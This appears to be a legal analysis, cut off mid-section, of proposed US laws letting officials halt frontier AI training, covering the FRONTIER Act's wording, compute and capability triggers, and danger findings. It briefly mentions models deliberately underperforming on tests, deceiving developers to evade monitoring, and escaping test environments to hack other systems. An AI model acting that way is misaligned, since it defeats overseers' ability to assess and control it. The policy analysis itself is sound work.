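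Sanders and Casar propose the only ban that Congress would impose directly. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reports that they announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, which usually means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. No such system is publicly known to exist, so a ban on having one would stop no training run today. The bill could stop several runs if it banned attempts to build one, but developers would say they were building something else, and a court would need a test it could apply before the run finished.

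### Whether "development" includes training

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages by Obernolte and Trahan. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but thought it would do more harm than good as written, because it overrode so many state laws. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Obernolte introduced the shorter bill on July 23 with five cosponsors from both parties. In November, Trahan released a revision that would set a federal minimum states could exceed.

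Obernolte introduced the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) dated July 22. Section 8(a) would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an order "suspending or restricting a frontier developer's development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model. The Secretary must find that the activity presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Any of these clauses that Trahan kept in her revision would raise the same questions of wording.

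The grant in section 8 uses a clear verb, "suspending", but never mentions training. The bill defines "deploy" but not "development", and elsewhere it lists development and training separately. Its definition of a company's AI spending covers "development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation". Section 9, on state laws, refers several times to the "development, training, evaluation, or release" of a model. Courts presume that each word in a statutory list adds something. A developer would therefore argue that development means designing a model, writing the code and assembling the data, and that Congress left training out of section 8 on purpose.

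The government would have good answers. The bill defines a frontier developer as a company that "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, so a company becomes a developer by training a model. The bill lists spending on training under the heading "AI-related development expenditures". Section 8(d) extends an order to models "developed" after the order and "trained" on the suspended model's outputs, which treats training as the way companies develop models.

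Trahan's revision probably helps the government further. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it adds a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement, which the paper defines as the point at which AI can "autonomously train a more powerful successor". It would be odd for Congress to list a danger that arises in training and then give the Secretary no power over training.

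A court would probably read "development" to include training, because statutory lists often overlap and an order that suspended development but let training continue would achieve very little. But the developer would have a respectable argument against that reading, and after *Loper Bright* the Secretary's view would not settle the question. The department could not settle it by regulation either. Section 3 lists the subjects on which a new Under Secretary for AI Security may make rules, and the meaning of "development" is not among them. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* calls this rulemaking authority "narrow".

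The definition of a frontier model leaves a less obvious gap. A frontier model must be a foundation model, which the bill defines as a model "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". Nobody outside the company can use a model halfway through its first training run, and the company may not be using it yet either. The definition also requires that the model "was trained" with more than a set amount of computing power, which an unfinished model may not have reached. A developer could concede that development includes training and still argue that the Secretary may suspend only further training of an existing model.

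The government would reply that if an unfinished model never counted as a frontier model, nobody could have "initiated the training of" one. It would add that drafters put phrases about interstate commerce into bills to show that Congress has constitutional authority over the subject. Both points are sound, and a judge who saw the purpose of section 8 would probably accept them, but one who demanded clear authorization might not.

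A sentence stating that development includes the original training run and any later process that changes a model's weights, whether or not anyone has yet used the model, would deal with both problems. The drafters already had most of the language, because their definition of a frontier model counts the computing power used for the original run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification".

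### One developer or all of them

Section 8 lets the Secretary issue orders to individual firms. Each order must identify "the frontier developer subject to the order" and the model or models it covers. It must also describe "with reasonable particularity" the acts or circumstances that create the risk.

The Secretary might still be able to use it for a sector-wide halt. Courts normally read a singular word in a federal statute to include the plural, so a single order might name several developers. The Secretary could also issue a separate order to each one on the same day. There are so few frontier developers that the paperwork would be manageable, but the findings would be harder. The Secretary would have to show that each company's work on a specific model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and evidence that one laboratory had lost control of a model would do little to prove that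 about a competitor with different safeguards. The Secretary would have a better case if the danger came from a training method they all used, but would still need to know that each company was using it.

A set of orders would also not cover models that do not exist yet. A company that had finished one run and not begun the next would have no model in training for the Secretary to name. A company that had never trained a frontier model would not be a frontier developer. Either could start a run the day after the halt began. A class defined in the statute could include both kinds of company from the start.

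The government might point to section 8(a)(3), which allows restrictions on development "by or with respect to particular persons or categories of persons". In context, the phrase lets the Secretary narrow an order, for instance by barring foreign engineers from working on a model while others continue, but it would be a weak basis for binding competitors. *West Virginia v. EPA* is an unfavorable precedent for that use. The Court objected there partly because the EPA had usually based its limits on what an individual power plant could do to run more cleanly.

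An order binds the named developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows of the order and "acts in concert or participation" with them. Federal courts use much the same wording for injunctions. A cloud company that rents chips to the developer would have to stop supplying the halted training run once it knew of the order. The order would not cover a rival laboratory working independently.

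If Congress wants a sector-wide power, it should say so in section 8(a). The clause could allow an order against every frontier developer in a class that the order defines, on a finding that a practice common to the class creates the danger. Without such a provision, a sector-wide halt under the FRONTIER Act would depend on a separate finding for each developer, and any developer that won in court could resume training while the rest waited.

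### Modified and derived models

Under section 8(d)(3), an order to stop work on one model also covers any model that someone produces by modifying its weights, unless the Secretary provides otherwise. This is meant to stop a developer from copying the weights, changing them a little and continuing under a new name. The examples of modification include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are both further training, as well as quantization (storing the weights less precisely to save memory), pruning (deleting some of them) and merging with another model.

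The clause on derived models extends an order to any model developed after the order takes effect that is "trained, in substantial part, on the outputs, weights, or internal representations" of the named model. A developer could not use a suspended model to write training material for a successor and then claim that the successor was new. Laboratories now routinely use their current models to write and grade training material, so the clause might cover most of what a suspended developer would want to train next. An order against one model could therefore come close to halting the company's frontier work.

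How close the connection must be depends on "in substantial part", which the bill doesn't define. If the suspended model wrote a third of the training data, a court would probably find that substantial. If it only filtered out bad examples, or wrote the software that managed the training run, the successor would hardly have trained "on" its outputs. A developer might also have a second model half trained when the order arrives. The developer would say that this model was not "developed after service of the order", and the Secretary would say that development continues until training ends. The bill lets the Secretary avoid this dispute by naming the second model in the order or adding it by amendment.

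Developers can reasonably object that the Secretary must make a finding about the named model, but the order extends to derived models automatically, without any finding that they are dangerous. It would cover a small, harmless model that learned from a suspended one's answers. However, the Secretary may exempt models in the order and must lift it for any activity that would not present an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer may apply for this relief and must get an answer within 14 days. These provisions make the clause easier to defend in court, although the developer must still ask for an exemption that the Secretary could have included in the original order.

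Covering derived models does not make the order bind more people. If a foreign laboratory had already trained a model on the suspended model's replies, or strangers had downloaded its weights, the order's terms would cover their models, but the order would not bind the laboratory or the strangers unless they were acting in concert with the developer.

### The exclusivity clause

Section 8 would give the Secretary a new power, and subsection (l) would make that section the "exclusive means" by which anyone in the federal government, "including the President", may limit a developer's work on a frontier model because that work presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Courts could not read any other law as authorizing such an action unless that law "expressly refers to this section". An action taken in any other way would be unenforceable, and a developer could sue to stop it.

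In Robert Jackson's scheme from the steel seizure case, an order that follows section 8 falls in category one, because Congress has authorized it. If a President found that procedure too slow and instead halted the same model for the same reason under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, his order would fall in category three, because the exclusivity clause expressly forbids it. Without that clause, he could argue for category two. Felix Frankfurter had to infer a prohibition on Truman's seizure from how Congress voted in 1947, but here a court could rely on the text of the statute.

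Congress has written a clause like section 8(l) before. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 and a companion provision made certain procedures the exclusive means of conducting electronic surveillance inside the United States. After the September 11 attacks, the Bush administration intercepted some international calls without the warrants the act required. The Justice Department later argued that Congress had implicitly allowed this when it authorized force against al-Qaeda. In 2008 Congress amended the law so that only an express authorization would count, just as section 8(l) requires an express reference. No appeals court decided whether the program was lawful, partly because secrecy made it hard for anyone to prove they had been a target, whereas a developer could easily prove it was under a halt order.

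The requirement that later laws expressly refer to section 8 has less force than it appears to. The Supreme Court noted in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012) that one Congress cannot force a later one to use particular words. If Congress created another halt power in 2030 and plainly meant it to stand alone, a court should give it effect even if the new law did not mention section 8.

The best argument for accepting the exclusivity clause is that the President would give up very little power over training. Existing export and sanctions laws are a poor basis for stopping an American company's training run in an American data center. In exchange, the government would get an express power in category one. The clause would also support that power in court by showing that Congress chose this procedure deliberately and meant officials to follow it. Developers would gain protection against another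 directive like the one Anthropic received in June, which may make them less likely to fight the bill.

That protection would be incomplete, because the clause depends on the government's reason for acting. In June, Commerce relied on the risk of military-intelligence use by foreigners. If section 8(l) had been in force, the department could have said that this was not an imminent catastrophic risk, and Anthropic would have had to show that such a risk was the real reason "in whole or in substantial part". Courts sometimes look behind an official explanation. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the department's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed it was contrived. But the Court had an unusually full record, and a developer would have trouble assembling a similar one in the first weeks of a halt.

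The imminence requirement also leaves an odd gap. Section 8(l) would not cover a danger that the President thought was grave but two years away, so that President would be freer to try another statute than one who thought disaster was close. A developer would answer that Congress had set imminence as the minimum for any halt. That is a fair inference, but Congress would not have said so expressly, and the government would be arguing from category two.

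The clause would restrict the government more where its existing powers are stronger. Making weights available to a foreign customer counts as deployment under the bill, and export law probably covers weights. If Commerce required a license for such transfers because it feared an imminent biological attack, it could enforce the requirement only through section 8, where orders expire and need fresh findings. Read literally, the clause might also let a developer challenge an agency that stopped buying a model because it thought the model was about to cause a catastrophe, though a court would probably resist that reading. Exempting weight exports and the government's own purchases would remove both problems.

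The drawbacks of section 8(l), the exclusivity clause, would matter most if the whole industry posed a danger. Section 8 lets the Secretary act against individual firms, and section 8(l) rules out any other federal action on the same ground, including action against every developer at once. A President who believed that the whole industry was about to cause a disaster would have to rely on a set of individual orders or go back to Congress. The President's existing authority for a sector-wide halt is weak, so the clause would take away only a poor legal argument. Still, a sponsor who wants sector-wide halts to be possible should accept the clause only if the bill also widens section 8(a).

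A President could also claim that the Constitution gives him powers the clause cannot remove. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) the Supreme Court upheld a President's action in category three, but the case was about recognizing foreign governments, a power the Court held to be his alone. No such exclusive power covers research by a private company in the United States. His claim would be much stronger if a model were already taking part in an attack on the country, since Presidents have long claimed a power to repel sudden attacks without waiting for Congress.

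The clause binds only federal officials. In November, California unveiled AI safety proposals that include emergency shutdowns, Hashim and colleagues reported. The July text overrides new state rules on disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting, but a state shutdown order does not clearly fall under any of these. A developer protected from a second federal halt could therefore still face one from California.

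## Should the trigger be computing power, capability or both?

Congress would do best to use both, for different purposes. Training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, is easy to measure and fairly easy to predict, so it can determine which companies and models a statute covers. However, it is a poor guide to whether a particular model is dangerous. Tests and safety incidents are better evidence, but they tend to come late, and experts often disagree about them.

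People who want to slow AI down usually define their goal in terms of capability. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given country build AIs above a specified capability level. Most US bills, however, start from a compute threshold, a legal cutoff measured in computing operations. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, these thresholds are modeled on President Biden's 2023 executive order, and some bills add a test of revenue or cost.

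### How to count compute

Engineers estimate the compute in a training run with a short formula:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters here are the model's weights. Many large models use only some of their weights on any given piece of text, and these are called the active parameters. A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the chips perform about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter to produce the model's prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per active parameter, for a total of about six.

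A model with a trillion (10^12) active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The FRONTIER Act sets its threshold at 10^26, which this model would exceed. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, uses the same threshold. Outside analysts estimated in October 2025 that only a few models exceeded it, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

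The government can also check the number of operations against the hardware used. If each of 100,000 chips sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the cluster performs 4 × 10^19 a second. It reaches 10^26 operations after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, and finishes the example run in about 35 days. A developer that disputed the count would have to explain how else it used the chips during that time.

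The bill also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. But when a company fine-tunes someone else's model, the total appears to include the original training run. A startup that downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it for a weekend would then have a frontier model, though it could argue that it never "trained" one.

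### Runs that have not yet crossed the line

The July text defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. On a strict reading, the Secretary of Commerce would have no authority over the example run for its first 29 days and could suspend it only during the last six. A developer could also stop just short of the threshold, test the model, and decide whether to continue.

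The government would respond by citing the phrase "initiated the training of" in the definition of a frontier developer. A company initiates training before it has used any compute, which suggests that a model can be a frontier model from the day a large run begins. But a court could adopt the strict reading, which leaves out planned runs, and still give the phrase a meaning, because it could refer to a company whose run has crossed the threshold and is still going.

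California's wording would help the developer. SB 53 covers a developer that "has used, or intends to use" the specified amount of computing power. The FRONTIER Act follows SB 53's definitions closely but omits "intends to use", and a developer would argue that its drafters did so on purpose. That inference is weaker than one from Congress's own earlier statutes, but it would give a judge who wanted clear authorization for a halt some reason to say that Congress had not authorized this one.

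Established companies could make the same argument. Anthropic or OpenAI would count as a frontier developer because of its past models, but section 8 allows the Secretary to suspend development "of a frontier model", so the model being trained must qualify too. The Secretary might avoid this problem by issuing an order against an older model, since the clause on derived models covers "any model" trained in substantial part on the older one's outputs and sets no minimum compute. The Secretary would then have to show that the older model was dangerous.

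A better definition would cover any model that a developer "has trained, is training or intends to train" with more than 10^26 operations. Intent is not hard to prove for a project of this size, because the company has to reserve chips and approve a budget months ahead. Congress could make it easier to prove by requiring developers to file the planned number of operations before a run begins.

The July text has two smaller errors in the same definitions. The definition of a frontier developer cites "subsection (l)" of section 2, but that section has only numbered paragraphs. The electronic text also writes the threshold as "10✖26", which is 260 if read literally. Judges correct obvious errors like these, but a sponsor should fix them before a developer's lawyers find them.

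### Why a fixed line goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* reports that efficiency often doubles every 16 months. If that held for four years, a developer could match a model trained today at a threshold of 10^26 operations with an eighth of the compute, about 1.25 × 10^25 operations. A fixed threshold would miss the new model while still catching older, less efficient ones.

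Section 3(f) of the House bill lets the new Under Secretary for AI Security raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. It also requires a threshold "best calculated" to cover models that present catastrophic risk and exclude those that do not, taking account of efficiency gains. If those gains make smaller models dangerous, the criteria would require a lower threshold, which the Under Secretary has no power to set. The review required at least every two years covers only whether an increase is warranted.

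The rule runs one way because algorithms are improving and chips are also getting cheaper, so more companies can afford any given amount of compute each year. In October, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, attacked a draft bill written by Anthropic that used a threshold of 10^25. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports his warning that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. The arithmetic partly supports him. A startup with 10,000 of the chips in the example would pass 10^25 in 29 days. Renting them at $3 per chip-hour would cost about $21 million, a large sum, but one that many startups can raise.

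A computing-power threshold may come to cover too many companies and too few of the dangerous models. Raising or lowering it would make one of these problems worse, so no single number will fix both.

### What capability tests can show

A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do. A statute might set it, for instance, at the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon or to carry out AI research without human help.

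Before training starts, there is no model to test, so its performance can only be forecast. The best forecasts are of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first big run. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presented Anthropic's loss curve in response to one from OpenAI. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that laboratories adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only once their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone.

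Engineers can track loss throughout a training run, which is an advantage for a training halt. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage at which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do. A legal limit would also require every company to measure loss on the same text and keep that text out of its training data.

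Testers can test saved copies of the weights during the run. Early copies only continue text and do not follow instructions well, so most tests will understate what the finished model could do. A little fine-tuning can partly correct for this. The clearest results come near the end of the run, when the developer has already spent most of the money. A halt then could still prevent the last rounds of training, but a capability threshold is unlikely to stop a first run early.

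Developers will dispute the results. A model does better with more attempts, better tools and more skilled testers, so a company can call the government's setup unrealistic and the government can call the company's too weak. Chance also affects scores. If the threshold is 60 percent on 100 tasks and a model scores 63, the margin of error is between nine and ten points either way, so the model's true rate could easily be below the threshold. A model may also recognize a test and deliberately do badly.

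Developers may also argue, as Anthropic did about Fable 5, that much weaker models can do the same thing. A statute can reduce such disputes by requiring the agency to publish its test methods in advance, run the same tests on other available models and report the margin of error. It should also require developers to test their models, since a company could otherwise avoid the threshold by never measuring their capabilities.

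### Limits on growth in the SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, contains a different kind of trigger. Hashim and colleagues quote a clause that would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, require companies to "specify" and "adhere to bounds" on either "the rate of growth in capabilities" or "inputs to the development of frontier models". CAISI could also require set levels of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

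A limit on inputs could bar a company from using more than twice the compute of its last model within a year. The company would know before training whether a run would comply. Under a limit on growth in capabilities, it might discover that it had exceeded the limit only after training the model. CAISI would also need a unit of capability, and no single test score would work for long, because scores stop rising once models get nearly everything right.

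The clause could also cover inputs other than compute, such as the AI systems that now do some of the work of building their successors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for a law on frontier AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help improve the next one, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. A waiting period is easy to apply because it depends on a date, but it would only slow training, since engineers could carry on with the older model.

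The quoted words suggest that each company would write its own limits and CAISI would enforce them. Those limits would be easier to defend in court, because a company would struggle to argue that it did not understand a rule it wrote. But they would be less useful for a halt, because a company could propose, for example, to double its compute every six months. CAISI would need the power to reject such a proposal, and the statute should state that power expressly.

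### The rule against vague laws

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. Courts have long held that a law violates this guarantee if people of ordinary intelligence must guess at what it prohibits, or if it is so loose that officials can enforce it however they like.

How precise a law must be depends on what it regulates and how it punishes violations. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said that courts tolerate more uncertainty in business regulation because companies can study the rules and ask the regulator what they mean. Courts are also more lenient when the penalties are civil or when the law punishes only people who knew what they were doing. The FRONTIER Act needs more precision because violating an order can bring up to ten years in prison, but courts may allow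 it some leniency because the prison term applies only to willful violations.

The vagueness rule matters much less when Congress authorizes an official to order a halt than when it imposes a ban itself. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company breaks the law by continuing after it receives an order that names the model and describes the restrictions, not by training a model that turns out to be dangerous. The order therefore has to be clear about what must stop, but the trigger in the statute can be more general. A general trigger raises the separate question of whether Congress has given the official enough guidance.

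The bill to ban artificial superintelligence would have no such order to clarify what it prohibits. A company would have to judge for itself whether its next training run was illegal, perhaps at the risk of prison, so the definition of superintelligence would have to be clear on its own. "AI that surpasses humans at most tasks" would probably be too vague for a criminal law, because it doesn't specify which humans, which tasks or who measures.

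*Johnson v. United States* (2015) helps show which capability wording is safe. The Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes involving a "serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to apply those words to an imagined typical version of the crime, and they could not agree on what was typical. The Court did not doubt the validity of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a person actually did. A trigger based on tests of a particular model would therefore be safer than one based on the risks of "models of this type", which would be closer to the law the Court struck down.

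The timing of a capability limit also matters. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Court threw out findings that broadcasters had aired indecent material because the Federal Communications Commission had not given them fair notice that brief incidents could count as indecent. If CAISI announced a capability limit in June and penalized a company for a model finished in May, CAISI would probably lose in court for the same reason. An order to stop future training would be safer because it would not punish past conduct.

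Compute thresholds are much less exposed, though the count can be uncertain near the line. Training a model with a trillion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens uses 9 × 10^25 operations. Suppose the model then generates 1.5 trillion tokens of attempted answers in reinforcement learning and trains on all of them. That training adds 9 × 10^24 operations, for a total of 9.9 × 10^25, just under a threshold of 10^26. Generating the answers took another 3 × 10^24, which would push the total over the threshold, to 1.02 × 10^26, if it counts. The bill includes computing "for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally covers both steps, but Congress could easily add a sentence to settle the point.

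This sort of doubt would rarely defeat the statute. A company that is plainly covered by a law usually cannot escape it by showing that it would be unclear for someone else, so the example would not help a developer at 5 × 10^26. A developer close to the threshold could ask the department for a ruling or assume that it is covered.

### Combining the two

Congress could use computing power to determine which developers and models the law covers, and allow a halt only when a test result or an incident also indicates danger. A computing power trigger alone would allow halts in different situations than a capability trigger alone.

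| Situation | Compute alone | Capability alone | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large run, reassuring test results | Halt allowed | No halt | No halt |
| Large run, tests show a dangerous capability | Halt allowed | Halt allowed | Halt allowed |
| Large run, no tests yet | Halt allowed | No halt | No halt |
| Small model trained on a large model's answers, tests show a dangerous capability | No halt | Halt allowed | No halt |

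The combined design allows the fewest halts, which is a large part of its appeal in court. Companies can tell from the compute threshold in advance whether they could face a halt, and the threshold confines the power to a small class that Congress chose. The danger requirement answers the objection that a big model is not necessarily harmful. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* mentions critics who worry that thresholds change companies' incentives. The danger requirement eases that problem too, because a developer has less reason to stop at 9.9 × 10^25 operations if crossing the threshold only makes a halt possible.

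The last two rows of the table show what the design gives up. The statute can fairly easily close the gap for untested models by requiring tests at fixed points in a run, say each time the compute doubles after 10^25, and letting the Secretary suspend the run if the developer refuses. This power would be narrow and would depend on a simple fact, whether the developer refused a required test.

Small models are harder to cover with a computing threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10^25 operations, but it also lets the European Commission designate a model trained with less computing power if its capabilities are comparable. Congress could give the Secretary a similar power, provided the Secretary has to designate each model individually and give reasons. Otherwise, the government could not halt work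 on a small model that someone had distilled from a larger one using little computing power, unless it first had grounds for an order against the larger model. But the power would leave companies below the computing threshold unsure whether they were safe from a halt, so it should cover only models that reach a published capability threshold.

The FRONTIER Act already has part of the combined design. Compute determines what counts as a frontier model, and the Secretary must then find an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines by deaths, injuries or property damage. The bill also defines a "critical safety incident", but section 8 does not use the term. It covers four events:

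- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

An incident makes a good trigger because the government can prove it happened with logs and witnesses instead of relying on a forecast. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office cited models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" as a reason for the SAFE AI Act. Such a case would probably count as loss of control under the FRONTIER Act, but the bill doesn't define that phrase, and a company that shut the model down within minutes would say it never lost control.

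The statute could let the Secretary open a case after either an incident or a test result above a published threshold, but make any halt depend on the finding of danger. Incidents should not be the only trigger, since most of them involve models that are already running. An incident also should not be enough by itself to justify a halt, because the theft of one model's weights, for example, does not show that training the next model is dangerous.

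### Who may change the numbers

Without express permission, an agency cannot change a number that Congress wrote. The Clean Air Act required permits for plants that emitted more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year. Those figures were too low for carbon dioxide, which even modest buildings emit in such quantities, so the EPA used 100,000 tons instead. In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the agency could not rewrite a clear statutory threshold, even to make the program workable. Without section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could not raise the compute threshold, let alone lower it.

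California considered letting its attorney general update the law's definitions. Under the final version of SB 53, the state's Department of Technology instead recommends changes to the legislature, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. The department must review the definitions every year, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). This arrangement is very safe legally because elected legislators make every change. But it may be slow, and Congress would probably be slower than California.

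*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma": AI changes so fast that an early rule may entrench a bad policy, while a late one may leave people exposed to serious harm. That is a good argument for letting an agency adjust the threshold, and the Supreme Court has allowed Congress to delegate more power than that. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), it unanimously upheld a law that let the Attorney General temporarily add a drug to the list of controlled substances, making it a crime to sell, to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". The law listed factors he had to consider, required notice and limited how long the temporary listing could last.

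Congress should place similar limits on any power to lower the compute line, because lowering it would extend the agency's authority to companies that Congress had left out. Congress could set a range, such as 10^25 to 10^27, and let the Under Secretary choose a number within it under the criteria already in section 3(f). A court would then have little reason to doubt that Congress had accepted the lowest figure. The Under Secretary should have to take public comment and explain each change, as the bill already requires for increases.

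Capability thresholds need more room for change, since a test can become useless within a year. Congress should name the dangerous abilities in the statute, such as helping to build biological weapons, and let the agency choose the tests and passing scores. If the agency could also add new kinds of danger, a developer would argue that the agency, rather than Congress, was deciding what the halt power was for.

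## What must the government find before it orders a halt?

An official who orders a halt should have to find that a developer's work creates a serious danger, describe how the harm would happen, and explain in writing why the order can't wait. This finding of danger is the main limit on the power and what a developer is most likely to challenge in court. The FRONTIER Act specifies how large the harm must be but is vague about how likely and how imminent it must be.

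### The FRONTIER Act's definition

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier developer's work will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of these things:

- provides help, not otherwise publicly available, with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
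- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or a user

An *imminent* catastrophic risk is one that is "present or impending".

The figures of 50 people and $1 billion measure harm. Only the word "material" deals with probability, and the bill doesn't define it. A one-in-ten chance of 60 deaths might be material, and so might a one-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths, but a judge would have no text on which to base either conclusion.

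The single-incident rule leaves out harm that accumulates over many incidents. If a model committed thousands of small frauds that together cost $2 billion, the developer would argue that each fraud was a separate incident. A fall in share prices would not count either, because the bill does not treat lost equity value as a loss of property.

The bill is unclear about whether a danger counts if other AI models already pose it. It excludes information that people can get in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", so a developer could not use that exclusion by pointing to a rival's chatbot. But the weapons clause covers only help that is "not publicly available", and help from a rival's chatbot arguably is publicly available. Anthropic made that kind of argument about Fable 5, and Congress should decide whether the law should accept it.

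To halt training, the Secretary of Commerce must also connect the training to the harm. A half-trained model in a data center hurts nobody unless someone steals it, its developer uses it, or it escapes. A developer would therefore argue that the Secretary should let training finish and ban only the release. The definition supports the Secretary because it lists "development" and "storage" among the activities that can contribute to a catastrophe, but the Secretary should still explain in the finding why banning release would not be enough.

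### The written finding and the lower bar for provisional orders

Before issuing a final order, the Secretary must set out the factual basis and main reasons for the finding. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the department must also apply them to the developer's work in a technical assessment. But the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish any methods, and without them the department would never have to do an assessment. A deadline for publishing the methods would fix this.

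To issue a provisional order, the Secretary need only make a "preliminary determination" of the same danger, with or without a technical assessment. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing the order, but may skip this step by explaining in writing that the danger leaves no time for it.

If the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, a phrase the bill also leaves undefined. Federal contracting rules use it for suspending companies suspected of fraud, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief that a particular act occurred. In *Horne Brothers v. Laird* (1972), the federal appeals court in Washington compared it to the probable cause that police need for an arrest. That standard is sensible for a short first order. But it was written for acts that have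 already happened, so Congress should say that a reasonable belief about a future danger is enough.

### Danger standards in older laws

Officials already stop private businesses under several statutes that require a finding of danger.

| Law | What the official must find | How soon the harm must come |
|---|---|---|
| Mine Act (1977) | A condition reasonably expected to cause death or serious physical harm | Before anyone can correct the condition |
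| Hazardous-materials transportation law | A substantial likelihood of death, serious injury or similar harm | Before a formal proceeding to reduce the risk would end |
| Pesticide law | Likely unreasonable harm to people or the environment | During the time it takes to cancel the product's registration |
| IEEPA (1977) | An "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad | No time limit |

The first three laws measure urgency by how long a slower remedy would take. None of them requires a disaster within hours or days.

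#### Mines

In August 2012 a federal inspector in an Alabama coal mine measured more than 5 percent methane in a roof cavity, enough to explode, and ordered mining in the area to stop. The company argued that an explosion was improbable because a nearby vehicle would have to spark at exactly the right angle. In *Secretary of Labor v. Jim Walter Resources, Inc* (2015), Commissioner Nakamura voted to uphold the order. The government had to prove, on the balance of the evidence, that the inspector had reasonably concluded there was an imminent danger from what he knew or could readily have learned, but it did not have to state the probability of an accident.

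Two other commissioners thought explosive methane alone justified the order, without any evidence about sparks, because methane takes very little energy to ignite and Congress had recognized that a mine always contains possible ignition sources.

The same disagreement would arise over AI. A model's ability to help build a weapon is like the methane, and a terrorist who gains access to the model is like the spark. The Secretary would want to rely on the ability alone. But the two commissioners had a record of explosions that had killed hundreds of miners, and Congress has no comparable record for AI. If Congress wants a dangerous capability to be enough to justify a halt, it should write that into the statute.

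Inspectors have also lost some of these cases. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission (1991) found no imminent danger in a Colorado mine where methane had passed 1.5 percent, partly because the gas had not reached an explosive level. Weisberger (1995), an administrative law judge, dismissed an order because the inspector had not been specific enough about the immediate threat. A finding that advanced AI is dangerous in general would probably fail for the same reason.

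#### Pesticides and hazardous cargo

Pesticide cases are more helpful to a government that fears a slow danger. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (1972), the appeals court in Washington held that a hazard is imminent if serious harm is substantially likely during the year or two a full proceeding would take, even without a crisis. Three years later the same court largely upheld the suspension of aldrin and dieldrin, two insecticides that had caused tumors in laboratory mice. People were already being exposed, though any human cancers might take decades to appear.

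An emergency order can rest on even weaker evidence. In *Dow Chemical v. Blum* (1979), a federal judge in Michigan upheld an emergency ban on most uses of a weedkiller, although he wrote that he would not have ordered the ban himself on that evidence.

In pesticide cases, Congress requires the manufacturer to prove that its product is safe, but the FRONTIER Act puts the burden of proof on the Secretary.

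Under the hazardous-materials law, an emergency finding can support an order against a whole industry. In 2014, after a series of oil train accidents, the Transportation Department ordered everyone who shipped crude oil by rail to test it properly first. But the order set conditions for shipping crude oil rather than halting it.

#### Threats under IEEPA

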